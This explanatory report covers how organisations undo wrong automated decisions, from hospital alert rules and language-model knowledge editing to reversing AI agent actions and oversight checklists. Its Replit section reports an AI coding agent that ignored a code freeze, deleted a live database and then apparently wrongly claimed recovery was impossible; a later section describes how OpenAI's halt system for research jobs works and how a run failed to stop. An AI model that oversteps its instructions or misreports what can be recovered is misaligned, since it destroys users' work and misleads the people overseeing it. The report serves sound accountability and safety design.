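One broken rule concerned patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is riskier when potassium is low. It was meant to fire if a patient's potassium was below 3.0 or had not been tested for 90 days. Clinicians complained that it fired for patients with normal results, which happened because the potassium field sometimes held a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. Staff changed the rule to require a number below 3.0, and alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Read literally, the new rule no longer warns about patients who have had no recent test, so some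 of the alerts it removed may have been useful.

Aaron and colleagues also tested ways of deciding which rules to check first. Since 75 of the 120 rules had a fault, 20 rules picked at random would include about 12 faulty ones.

| Rules ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 8 |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 |
| Share of comments that a trained classifier picked out | 17 |

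Counting comments did worse than chance, while a simple list of angry words did almost as well as the classifier. The hospital group chose to send its staff every comment from the previous day, with the angry ones highlighted. Similarly, the caseworker's note that the wages appear twice is more useful to C's agency than the number of overrides.

#### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee asked clinicians to help repair the rules behind its alerts. The hospital had 419 alerts, which fired about 488,000 times a week. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes two three-month rounds of the programme, called Clickbusters, in 2020.

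The 24 participants each chose one or more alerts and followed a ten-step process. They studied each alert's logic and history, read override comments, reviewed the medical evidence, agreed changes with the affected departments, and tested the result. The organisers awarded points and prizes.

Participants reviewed 84 alerts, of which the hospital changed 42, turned off 10 and left 32 alone. The number of alerts fell by about 71,000 a week, or 15%, adjusted for changes in the alerts nobody had touched. Withdrawing one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for about 41,000 of that drop, more than all the other changes together.

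Clinicians saw fewer alerts, which saves them time, but McCoy and colleagues did not measure whether the remaining alerts were more accurate or whether patients were safer.

#### When the rule has not changed

A rule can start producing bad alerts without anyone editing it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

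One of the eleven warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April, but technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The increase came around the time the Mayo Clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Restoring an earlier version of the rule would not have helped, because the change was in the hospital's practice.

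### What should go on an exception list?

An exception is safest when it depends on a specific fact. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers 101,492 drug allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. In 52% of the alerts, the patient had already received the same drug after the hospital recorded the allergy.

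Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital may be able to suppress these alerts safely, since the patients presumably tolerated the drug. This would remove half of the alerts. But the study checked whether patients had received the drug, not whether they had reacted to it. A safer exception would also require a record that the patient had no reaction.

An exception for C's agency should likewise cover only claims with two matching wage entries, not every claim that uses the income feed. It also needs an owner and a review date, because staff may forget that the feed is still faulty once the exception stops the complaints.

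### Why are overrides poor training data?

*Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes a common way for systems to learn from corrections. Users press a button to correct the model's output, and developers add the corrections to the training data and retrain the model, perhaps daily or once they have collected enough. This keeps the model up to date, but retraining can be expensive, and making frequent corrections distracts users from their main work.

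One correction will rarely change a model that has learned from thousands of cases, so retraining would not reliably protect C. If staff change her label to "not fraud" but leave the duplicated wages in the training data, retraining could also lead the model to associate unexpectedly high wages with honesty. It might then miss someone who is hiding a second job. Staff need to correct the wages as well as the label.

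#### People make mistakes too

An override is one person's judgement. The best evidence on how often such judgements are right comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which describes faulty risk scores from a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool scored reports of possible child neglect or abuse from 1 to 20 to help call workers decide which to investigate. Reports with the highest predicted risk that a child would be removed from home carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

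Workers overrode this label, by not investigating the report, in 34% of all cases that carried it and in 43% of cases where faulty data had made it wrong. An override was therefore fairly weak evidence that the score was wrong. Workers could also have good reasons to override a correct score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They could still see the county's original records, which probably helped them notice what the score had missed. A model trained on their overrides would learn more about underestimated risk than overestimated risk.

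More recent studies of language models in clinics show the same problem. In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 warnings that an AI gave clinicians about their notes. They rated 92% of the AI's outputs safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Training the AI to copy those clinicians would probably make it worse.

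The lack of an override is also weak evidence that the output was right. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from clinics in Kenya. The AI made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final record. A developer who treated every uncorrected output as approved would train the model to repeat those harmful recommendations.

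The reasons people give are not always reliable either. Doctors at the Alabama hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often pick a meaningless reason to dismiss an allergy alert. The doctors chose "Allergy information not correct" for only 0.4% of overrides, although half of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had received since the allergy was recorded.

#### Only reviewed cases get a label

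In Allegheny County, a social worker visited the family only if the call worker decided to investigate, which happened for about 45% of reports. Nobody learned what a visit would have found in the rest. Call workers also used the tool's scores to help decide whom to investigate, so a model trained on the results of these visits would learn from cases selected partly using an earlier model's scores.

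Appeals create a similar gap, as an invented example shows. Of 10,000 people flagged for fraud, 300 appeal and 200 of them win. The agency then checks a random 5% of the other 9,700 and finds that 97 of these 485 were also wrongly flagged. Each checked case stands for 20 others like it, including itself, so the estimated number of wrong flags is

200 + (97 × 20) = 2,140, or 21.4%.

From the appeals alone, the agency would estimate an error rate of 67%. If it retrains the model, it can correct for this by giving each randomly checked case 20 times the weight of an appealed case.

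The agency also needs to check for fraud among some people the software did not flag. People rarely appeal against a decision in their favour, so missed fraud hardly ever produces an override. A fraud model trained only on appeals would keep learning to flag fewer people, whether or not that made it more accurate.

### Can a company edit one mistake out of a language model?

Retraining a large language model to correct one fact is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore developed methods that find the weights with the most influence on an answer and change only those. For example, an agency's chatbot might say that people can earn 500 a month before their benefit falls, when the limit is actually 600. Researchers judge an edit like this in four ways:

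- **Reliability:** the chatbot gives 600 when someone asks the original question.
- **Generalisation:** it gives 600 when someone words the question differently.
- **Locality:** its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.
- **Portability:** it can work out that someone who earns 550 keeps the full benefit.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several editing methods with SCR, a simple alternative that doesn't change the model's weights. SCR stores the corrected facts as text and gives the model the relevant ones when someone asks a question. The table shows results for a small reasoning model after a long series of edits. AlphaEdit was the strongest of the methods that change the weights.

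| Measure (%) | Unedited model | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 3.0 | 46.0 | 90.0 |
| Generalisation | 3.0 | 35.0 | 90.0 |
| Locality | 15.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Portability | 4.4 | 7.6 | 45.3 |

AlphaEdit did better on an ordinary chat model, Llama 3.1, scoring 69% on reliability and 56% on generalisation, but only about 8% on locality and 9% on portability. The locality scores are less bad than they look, since even the unedited reasoning model scored only 15.5%. The portability scores are more worrying for anyone correcting a chatbot, because people usually ask about their own situation rather than for the rule itself.

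#### Why edits interfere with each other

Ren and colleagues explain the damage in terms of geometry. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. If *s* is the typical size of the signal in one direction and an edit shifts it by *c*, the relative change is

*R* = |*c*| / *s*.

A shift of 0.002 matters little where *s* is 1, but where *s* is 0.01 it changes the signal by 20%. In the worst case, ten such edits would all push the same way and change the signal by 200%, which may disturb answers unrelated to the edited facts. Edits can also partly cancel out. In the experiments, larger values of *R* generally went with worse performance for two older methods, but the link was not statistically significant for AlphaEdit.

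#### Damage that the usual tests miss

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to each of two small models, using several methods. In three of the five combinations of model and method, the edited model did no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The edits still appeared to succeed every time, and the standard check on neighbouring facts showed nothing unusual.

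A gentler editing method left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%, but the model became worse at deciding which documents to believe. Anand gave the model a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question. It answered 59% of the questions correctly before the edits and 47% afterwards, although none of the questions concerned an edited fact. The test was deliberately hard, since most searches do not return two bad documents out of three.

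Newer methods may hold up better. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept about the same general abilities on most tests after 10,000 edits, and still did well after 20,000. But results vary greatly with the model and the task:

- The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) was still ahead of its rivals after 40 edits on one model, but was already declining by then on another.
- In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which tested medical facts, one common method fell to almost zero accuracy after 50 to 100 edits, while AlphaEdit kept a moderate level.
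- *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a sharp drop by 50 edits in models that also process images. With several methods, the models remembered the latest edits much better than the earliest.

A company would therefore have to test an editing method on its own model. Most of these experiments used small open models, and the results may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

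#### Do edits survive further training?

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular task. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 configurations and found that edits to a model generally decayed after fine-tuning. In one case, 93% of 1,000 AlphaEdit changes to Llama 2 worked before fine-tuning, compared with 50% after a light form of fine-tuning and 24% after a form that updated all the weights.

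With a different model and editing method, the success rate of edits fell only from 99.1% to 98.7% after full fine-tuning. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that an older model kept its original knowledge better than its edited facts. Anyone who fine-tunes an edited model should therefore test every edit again, even if the new training is unrelated to those facts.

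### Corrections stored as instructions

It is usually easier to correct a language model by adding text to its input. According to *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), what AI products call memory is mostly notes that the software stores outside the model and adds to its input. A correction stored this way works only if the software adds the right note and the model applies it.

Natangelo illustrates the problem with an invented example. A user's saved notes mention favism, an inherited condition that makes some drugs dangerous. The model suggests aspirin, the user objects, and the model then suggests another drug with the same risk. It has dropped aspirin but has not applied the reason for the objection to the next drug.

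Andrikopoulos (2026), a systems engineer writing from his own work, points out in *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* that a correction made only in conversation disappears when the session ends, so someone has to write it into a file that the model reads at the start of each session. Even then, the instruction only makes the right behaviour more likely. If two instructions conflict, the output becomes less predictable, and no error message appears.

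He advises wording each instruction so that it would prevent at least two different future errors. Suppose C's agency uses a language model to summarise claims. Telling the model that C's wages for March are wrong would help only her, but telling it to report any two entries with the same employer, month and amount would help other claimants too. Ordinary code would be better still, because it would make this check every time. Andrikopoulos recommends replacing instructions with code wherever possible.

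Old instructions also need reviewing, because each one competes with the others for the model's attention. But an instruction that works perfectly may look useless, since the error never appears. Andrikopoulos suggests testing an instruction by giving the model tasks designed to provoke the error, with and without the instruction. He does not report how much difference stored instructions make.

The SCR results, which are the closest thing to a measurement, suggest that stored text works well for direct questions, including reworded ones, but much less well when the model has to reason from the correction. Ren and colleagues also found that methods like SCR generally slow down answers. A company that combines stored text with many weight edits takes a further risk, because Anand's edited models became worse at judging the text they were given.

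### Returning to an earlier version or withdrawing the system

Returning to an earlier version works only if a recent change caused the error, so it would not help C, whose stored wages were wrong. It also removes every other correction staff have made since that version, and they have to put those back. McCoy and colleagues recommend making only one or a few changes at a time and keeping a history of versions, which limits how much a return to an earlier version would undo.

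Withdrawing a system makes sense when it has little value, as with Vanderbilt's chronic illness alert, or when serious harm continues and nobody can find the cause. If C's agency withdrew its fraud model, it would have to check claims another way or accept more fraud.

### Regression tests

A later change to the system could undo whichever fix the agency chooses. Regression tests, which staff rerun after each change, can reveal whether that has happened. Testing only C's case would not be enough, since software that never flagged anyone would pass.

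| Stored case | Correct result | Fault that a wrong result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wages as the feed delivered them, with a duplicate | One entry remains and payments continue | The import check has stopped working |
| Two genuine payments from one employer in a month | Both entries remain | The import check is too broad |
| A confirmed fraud that scores 0.82 | The software flags it | Someone has raised the threshold, or the model now misses this kind of fraud |
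| An honest claimant with correct wages | Payments continue | A new model has introduced a different error |

The first case has to start with the data as it arrived. If staff stored C's corrected wages instead, the test would pass even when the import check had failed. The tests should also compare decisions rather than exact scores, because a new model could reasonably give C a score of 0.31 instead of 0.35.

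Testing for missing flags matters because people rarely report them. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that hospital alerts that fail to appear are particularly hard to detect. Common causes of faults included software upgrades, changes to codes and accidental edits to rules. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar faults across different hospitals and record systems. An agency should therefore rerun its tests after a supplier changes a code or a format, even if nobody has changed the fraud model.

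#### Updates that break correct decisions

A new model can be more accurate overall and still make new mistakes. Suppose the old model gets 92% of 10,000 cases right, and the new one corrects 500 of its errors but introduces 300 others. Accuracy rises to 94%, but 300 people whom the old model treated correctly would now get a wrong decision.

The new model gets about 3.3% of the previously correct decisions wrong, and a test on a few stored cases could easily miss this. If the stored cases were a random selection of those previously correct decisions, 20 of them would have only a 48% chance of including one that the new model gets wrong, while 100 would have a 96% chance. The agency can learn more by running both models on last month's claims and having staff review a sample of the decisions that differ before the new model affects anyone's payments.

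Language models need repeated tests because they can answer the same question differently each time. If a model passes the same test 50 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. After a model's weights are edited, the tests should also cover general ability and the use of documents, because Anand's damaged models passed the usual checks.

Developers also have to keep the stored cases out of the training data. Otherwise, a model may pass the test because it has memorized the answers, and still get the next similar case wrong. An invented claimant with the same pattern of wages works as well as C's real file, and the agency then doesn't have to keep her records for years just to test its software.

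## How are the actions of an AI agent reversed?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or changing records. One instruction can lead to dozens of actions before anyone looks at the result. If a person then overrules the agent, somebody has to reverse each of those actions.

A database can usually cancel its own unfinished changes, but one agent task may edit files, add rows to a database, change settings and call a web service, as *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out. These systems each keep old versions in their own way or not at all, and they share no undo function. If several agents work on the same data, reversing one agent's work must leave the others' work intact.

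An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. If it picks the wrong customer at step 3, steps 4 to 40 probably concern the wrong customer too. The mistake is then in both the agent's context (the text the model works from) and the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the two separately. Software can always remove the later part of the context, but it can reverse only some of the changes to the outside world.

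### An agent pays the wrong person

Suppose an agency tells an AI agent to pay claimant C the 1,427 it owes her. The agent confuses C with D, another claimant with the same name. It edits D's record to show that the agency owes D 1,427, pays D the money, and sends D an email that mentions the fraud accusation against C. A caseworker notices the next morning.

| Action | What the agency can restore | What it can only compensate for |
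|---|---|---|
| Edit to D's record | The earlier entry, if the agency saved it | Anything staff did because of the wrong entry |
| Payment of 1,427 | Nothing, once D has the money | The loss, by asking D to repay it |
| Email to D | Nothing, once D has read it | The disclosure, by sending a correction and apologising to C |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person reversing the action must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. The edit to D's record can meet all three. The payment fails the second condition because the agency needs D or her bank to return the money, and the email fails the third.

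Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, also with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 and usually chose a more serious class for the rest. The figures don't account for how often agents use each tool.

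### GoEx, 2024

An early design for reversing agents' actions came from Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*. They argued that people find it hard to check an agent's code before it runs but much easier to judge the result. Their software therefore lets the agent act first, and the user then keeps the result or undoes it. It combined five methods:

- It saved versions of files, so that the user could return to an earlier one.
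- It tried out an action and its undo in an isolated copy.
- It paired each call to a web service with a second call that reverses it.
- It could hold a database change open until the user confirmed or cancelled it.
- Where no undo existed, as with email, it limited which services the agent could use.

Developers could supply the undo calls or let the model write them. A model may write an undo call that doesn't work, so the software recorded each result, which was meant to limit the model to one mistake. That would not help the agency if the one undo call that failed was for a payment of 1,427. Patil and colleagues described a design and working code but reported no experiments. Later researchers have developed each of the five methods further and tested some of them.

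### Saved checkpoints

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. The checkpoint is a pair,

*d* = (*c*, *s*),

where *c* is the agent's context and *s* is the state of its files. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint, and the software restores both parts. It also adds a note about what went wrong, so that the agent doesn't simply repeat the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a similar tool.

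Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, using the model GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding the agent's context but not its files did worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the two no longer matched. In another test, the agent retried 50 failed runs from the same point. It completed 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

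The researchers built this set of tasks. On an existing set, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. On the researchers' own tasks, the agent also received a message after each failed attempt describing the first requirement it had not met. An agent that pays D gets no such message, so a checkpoint does not help C until somebody notices the mistake.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace and can't undo anything an outside service has done. So if the caseworker returns the agent to a point before the payment, it may pay D a second time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that restoring a checkpoint can make an agent repeat outside actions unless the software records which ones have already happened.

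#### Checkpoints can erase later work

Restoring an old version also removes any changes other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a file that a colleague had later edited. They tried each method on eight cases, four with the colleague's edit in a separate paragraph from the agent's and four with it on the same line.

| Method | Separate paragraph | Same line |
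|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left both edits for a person to sort out | Left both edits for a person to sort out |
| Compare the versions and remove only the agent's edit | Removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work | Left both edits for a person to sort out |

In a test with Git, a tool programmers use to keep versions of their files, the standard command for removing the latest saved change removed a colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place. Databases allow a safer approach, in which the agency restores D's old entry only if her record still holds the value the agent wrote. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this restored a record if nobody had changed it since the agent did, and otherwise left it alone.

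### Trial runs in a copy

An agency can also let the agent work on a copy first. To test an undo call, GoEx runs the action and the undo in the copy and checks that the contents end up as they started. Copying a whole database takes a lot of computing resources, so the model writes a cut-down version for the test, which may leave out a detail that matters. If it contained only C, the agency would not learn from the trial that two claimants share her name.

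Patil and colleagues also suggested that online services offer a "dry run", which shows what an action would do without doing it. A preview showing D's claim number and date of birth would give the caseworker a fair chance of spotting the mistake. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that works out a recovery sequence for a person to inspect before approving the action. The software checks the sequence against current data but doesn't simulate everything the action would change.

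### Pairing each action with an undo call

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas, a method from databases, to groups of agents. In a saga, each step has its own compensating action to undo it. In the paper's main example, agents book the flights, hotels and train for a trip to Berlin and Cologne. SagaLLM records which bookings depend on which, so if the Cologne hotel booking fails, it can replan only the affected part of the trip. It stores confirmation numbers and cancellation terms outside the model because a model may lose track of them during a long task.

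Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, a family had to reorganise Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a plan that left the oven unattended and served dinner half an hour late. SagaLLM saved each person's position and the remaining constraints, then planned again from there. This is useful evidence about keeping track of a plan, but it is little evidence of whether real hotels and airlines would accept the cancellations. Current models are also much better than those of March 2025.

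STRATUS, whose agents repair faults in cloud computing systems, uses undo calls and checkpoints together. According to *POLAR*, it divides a repair into short groups of actions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent lists the actions taken, and STRATUS keeps or reverses each group based on a score for the severity of the fault. This works well if the score accounts for everything that matters. If a repair brings a website back but deletes a customer's files, a score based only on the website would still show an improvement.

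*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research in this area, found that the evidence for such methods comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Planarian, a system described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions when someone rolls the agent back. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. The agency could record "ask D to repay 1,427" as the compensating action for its payment, but D may have spent the money.

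### What if nobody knows whether an action took effect?

Staff need to know that an action happened before they can reverse it. Suppose the bank pays D but the connection fails before the bank's confirmation reaches the agent. The agent may treat this as an error and send the payment again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested how agents using two small open models handle a lost confirmation on 12 tasks. Each trial was run twice, once normally and once with the confirmation missing, giving 2,880 pairs. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was missing, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the cases they had handled correctly in the normal runs. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53% of trials.

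As with the agency's own corrections, a unique key on each request lets the service ignore repeats.

| Task | Success with a simple retry | Success with a key |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a subscription | 40.0% | 100% |
| Making a wire transfer | 65.0% | 100% |
| Renewing a service agreement | 0% | 0% |
| All 12 tasks | 42.8% | 53.5% |

The keys worked perfectly for both payments, but only three of the 12 services recognised them. The overall gain was small enough to be due to chance. A log kept on the agent's side hardly helped, with 43.9% success, because it recorded what the agent had requested and the test provided no way to check what the service had done.

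Larger commercial models also did much worse after a lost confirmation than in normal runs. A better model could check before it retries, but only if the service lets it look up earlier requests. The agency should therefore choose payment services that recognise keys and let staff search past payments.

### Delayed commitment

The agency could let the agent edit records immediately but hold its emails and payments in an outbox until they are approved. In D's case, the caseworker would delete the email and the payment from the outbox and restore one record.

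Delaying an action can cause problems. A database change that GoEx holds open can keep other users waiting, like any long transaction. The agent may also need a reply before it can continue. The facts can change during the delay, too. If C moves to another bank on Tuesday, a payment the agent prepared on Monday could go to a closed account. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that checks each proposed action again just before release, rejects any based on outdated information, and sends the rest in a form that is safe to repeat.

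### Limits on the damage

Some actions can't be delayed or undone, so the agency has to limit what the agent can do. It might let the agent read emails but not send them, or have it refer any payment above 500 to a person. The limit should cover each day's total as well as each payment, because the agent could otherwise send 1,427 as three payments below 500.

Such limits should be in the systems the agent uses, not just in its instructions. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) reports a small pilot in which agents configured computer networks through simpler or more detailed controls. The simpler controls made the agents more reliable but didn't change how often they affected other users. The network itself protected those users by keeping each customer's traffic separate.

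Asking a person to approve every risky action can take up much of the time the agent saves. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to records of 1,209 ordinary agent tasks. Under their rules, the agent would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. Of the 770 tasks it had completed successfully, only 119 would have run without a request for approval. Under a simpler rule, requiring approval for everything except reading, the agent would have asked 1,895 times, so the classification did not reduce the number of approvals in this test.

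Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, a guide for software designers, warns that repeatedly correcting an AI system can take people more time and effort than doing the task themselves. It advises designers to consider switching off a feature that needs frequent correction.

### The Replit database, July 2025

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze, but it deleted the application's live database.

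In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote at the time that he was told Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that every version of his database had been destroyed. He then found that the rollback did work. Vanlightly, a software engineer, writes that Lemkin ran it against the agent's advice and got his data back. Fortune (2025) also reports the recovery, and adds that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up that answer or had no information about the recovery options.

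Someone who believed the answer might have spent days rebuilding the database by hand. Staff should therefore use documentation and regular tests to find out what they can restore, rather than ask the agent that made the mistake.

The rollback also covered more than the error. According to a description quoted in The Stack, it affected the entire development environment, including the user's own edits and any database changes. Someone who used it a week after a deletion might lose a week of good work.

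Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Fortune reports that the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback systems, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separate databases would have helped Lemkin most, because the agent could then have deleted only a test copy.

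### Stopping an agent does not undo its actions

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company combines several layers of protection in case one fails. One of its safeguards is Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job gets its own ID number when it starts.
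2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
3. After a halt order, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the software refuses its later requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software relies on a cached copy of earlier permissions to handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. The system covers OpenAI's research but not its public products, which have separate shutdown arrangements.

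The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. In September, a research run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more actions in 35 seconds, or 4,500 in two and a half hours. Halting the agent does not reverse the actions it has already taken.

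Some of an agent's work may continue after it is halted. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process can keep running, although it gets no more output from the model. If the agent has already started a script that deletes old records, for example, the script might finish.

A halt can also leave a task half done. Suppose the caseworker stops the agency's agent after it pays D but before it records the payment. Another employee could see no payment on file and send the money again. The caseworker should still halt the agent first, so that it can't repeat its mistake during the repair. She can then check the bank's records and the sent emails to see what took effect, cancel anything still waiting, and reverse or compensate for the rest. She needs to be able to do all this without the agent. She also has to pay C, who still hasn't received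 her 1,427.

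## Who has to do what inside the organisation?

Clearing claimant C takes several teams. A caseworker can overrule the fraud decision, but she probably can't edit the debt ledger, approve payment of a late-rent fee or search 40,000 other claims. Unless someone is responsible for each job, each team can assume another has done it. Something similar may have happened at Meta, where engineers received an alert about the Colombian police cartoon but the image stayed in the match bank.

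### Five roles

| Role | Task | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Decides whether the automated decision was right | The finding, the facts reviewed, the likely cause, and the new facts that would reopen the case |
| Override owner | Confirms that every component has changed | For each component, the time of the correction, its result and what a later check found |
| Repayment team | Returns money and compensates for other losses | Each loss, the evidence for it, the amount paid and the date the money arrived |
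| Look-back team | Finds other people affected by the same error | The search it ran, the number of people found and the number put right |
| Suspending manager | Decides whether to stop all or part of the system | The time of the request, the decision, the reasons and the conditions for restarting |

Most agencies already have reviewers and a finance team, so the override owner is probably the role most often missing. The owner must be able to read every component or demand an answer from whoever runs it. Somebody else should make the corrections, because people easily overlook their own omissions. In a small company, one person may fill several roles, but a second person should still do the final check.

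The manager who decides whether to suspend may have to act before the other teams have finished. A caseworker who sees two duplicated wages in one morning can't tell whether the feed has affected two people or 2,000, so she needs to reach the manager that day. The manager should record refusals as well as suspensions, because otherwise it may later look as if nobody asked for a suspension.

### When may the agency close the case?

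The agency should keep one record for C and another for the error. It can close C's case when:

- every component matches the caseworker's decision, and the other agency has confirmed in writing that C is off its fraud list;
- a normal payment of 400 has reached her;
- she has received the 1,427 she is owed, or written reasons for any part the agency refuses;
- the software has scored her claim again without stopping her payments;
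- the agency has told her what it corrected and how to challenge anything it got wrong.

Waiting for the next scoring run could keep the case open for a month. If the other agency never replies, a senior manager can accept the gap and set a date to try again, but the record should show the item as unfinished and C should know about it.

The error record stays open until the agency has repaired the feed, passed its regression tests and corrected every case the look-back review found. If the agency kept only one record, it might close the error as soon as C had her money.

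A case in Georgia shows why repairing software and correcting past cases need separate entries. KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions and Take Years* describes a defect in the state's benefits software, which miscalculated how much to take back from people the state had overpaid. Some people lost their entire benefit. Officials said the defect was discovered in April 2022, and a fix went live in February 2024. The state still needed a separate change to correct the cases already affected, possibly more than 25,000.

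### The EDPS checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* helps those institutions assess their own human oversight. The table applies the checklist's main items to C.

| Checklist item | What it would give C's agency | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
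| Task descriptions state that operators may override | A caseworker with authority to clear C | Whether the payment engine follows her decision |
| Override buttons are easy to reach | A quick way to enter the finding | Where the entry goes next |
| The organisation records and analyses all overrides | Proof that she overruled the decision | Whether the other five places changed |
| Decisions are traceable to their grounds | The link from the wages to the score | Where the decision went afterwards |
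| Staff analyse root causes after failures | The fault in the income feed | Whether anyone has corrected the other claimants |
| Operators can pause or halt the whole system | No further wrong decisions | The decisions already made |
| More than one person oversees high-stakes decisions | A second opinion on C's case | Whether their joint decision takes effect |
| Auditors sample the decision logs | A check on the recorded decisions | Whether events matched the log |
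| People can appeal, and their feedback reaches the system | A way for C to complain | Whether a successful appeal restores her payments |
| Managers track measures such as override frequency | The number of overrides | The number that worked |

No item covers whether an override took effect elsewhere. The agency could satisfy every item while its ledger went on collecting C's debt. The audit items come closest, but an auditor who reads only the decision log would see a correct override and check no further.

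The earlier paper on which the checklist builds helps to explain the gap. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, when an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. If the operator succeeds, there is nothing to reverse. The EDPS recognises that checks of sampled decisions may come after the harm, but says little about how to repair it.

The EDPS does not present the checklist as a formal compliance test, so the omission is more a limit on its scope than a mistake. Organisations can add two questions: who confirms that each override has reached every component, and what did they find when they last checked?

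The checklist already suggests feeding users' feedback into retraining or system updates. Staff should review that feedback first, because unchecked feedback makes poor training data.

### What if a supplier controls the software?

The manager's power to suspend a system is of little use if only a contractor can stop it. According to KFF Health News, the consulting firm Deloitte has contracts worth at least $6 billion for benefit eligibility systems in 25 US states. Some of these states have found the software slow and expensive to change.

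#### How fast can the organisation stop it?

On 6 January 2026 a federal court barred Florida from ending certain people's Medicaid coverage on income grounds until it sent them clearer notices. The court found the existing notices too confusing to be constitutional. The case was not about whether each decision was right, but Florida faced the same practical problem as C's agency would, because it had to stop software from acting on its own findings.

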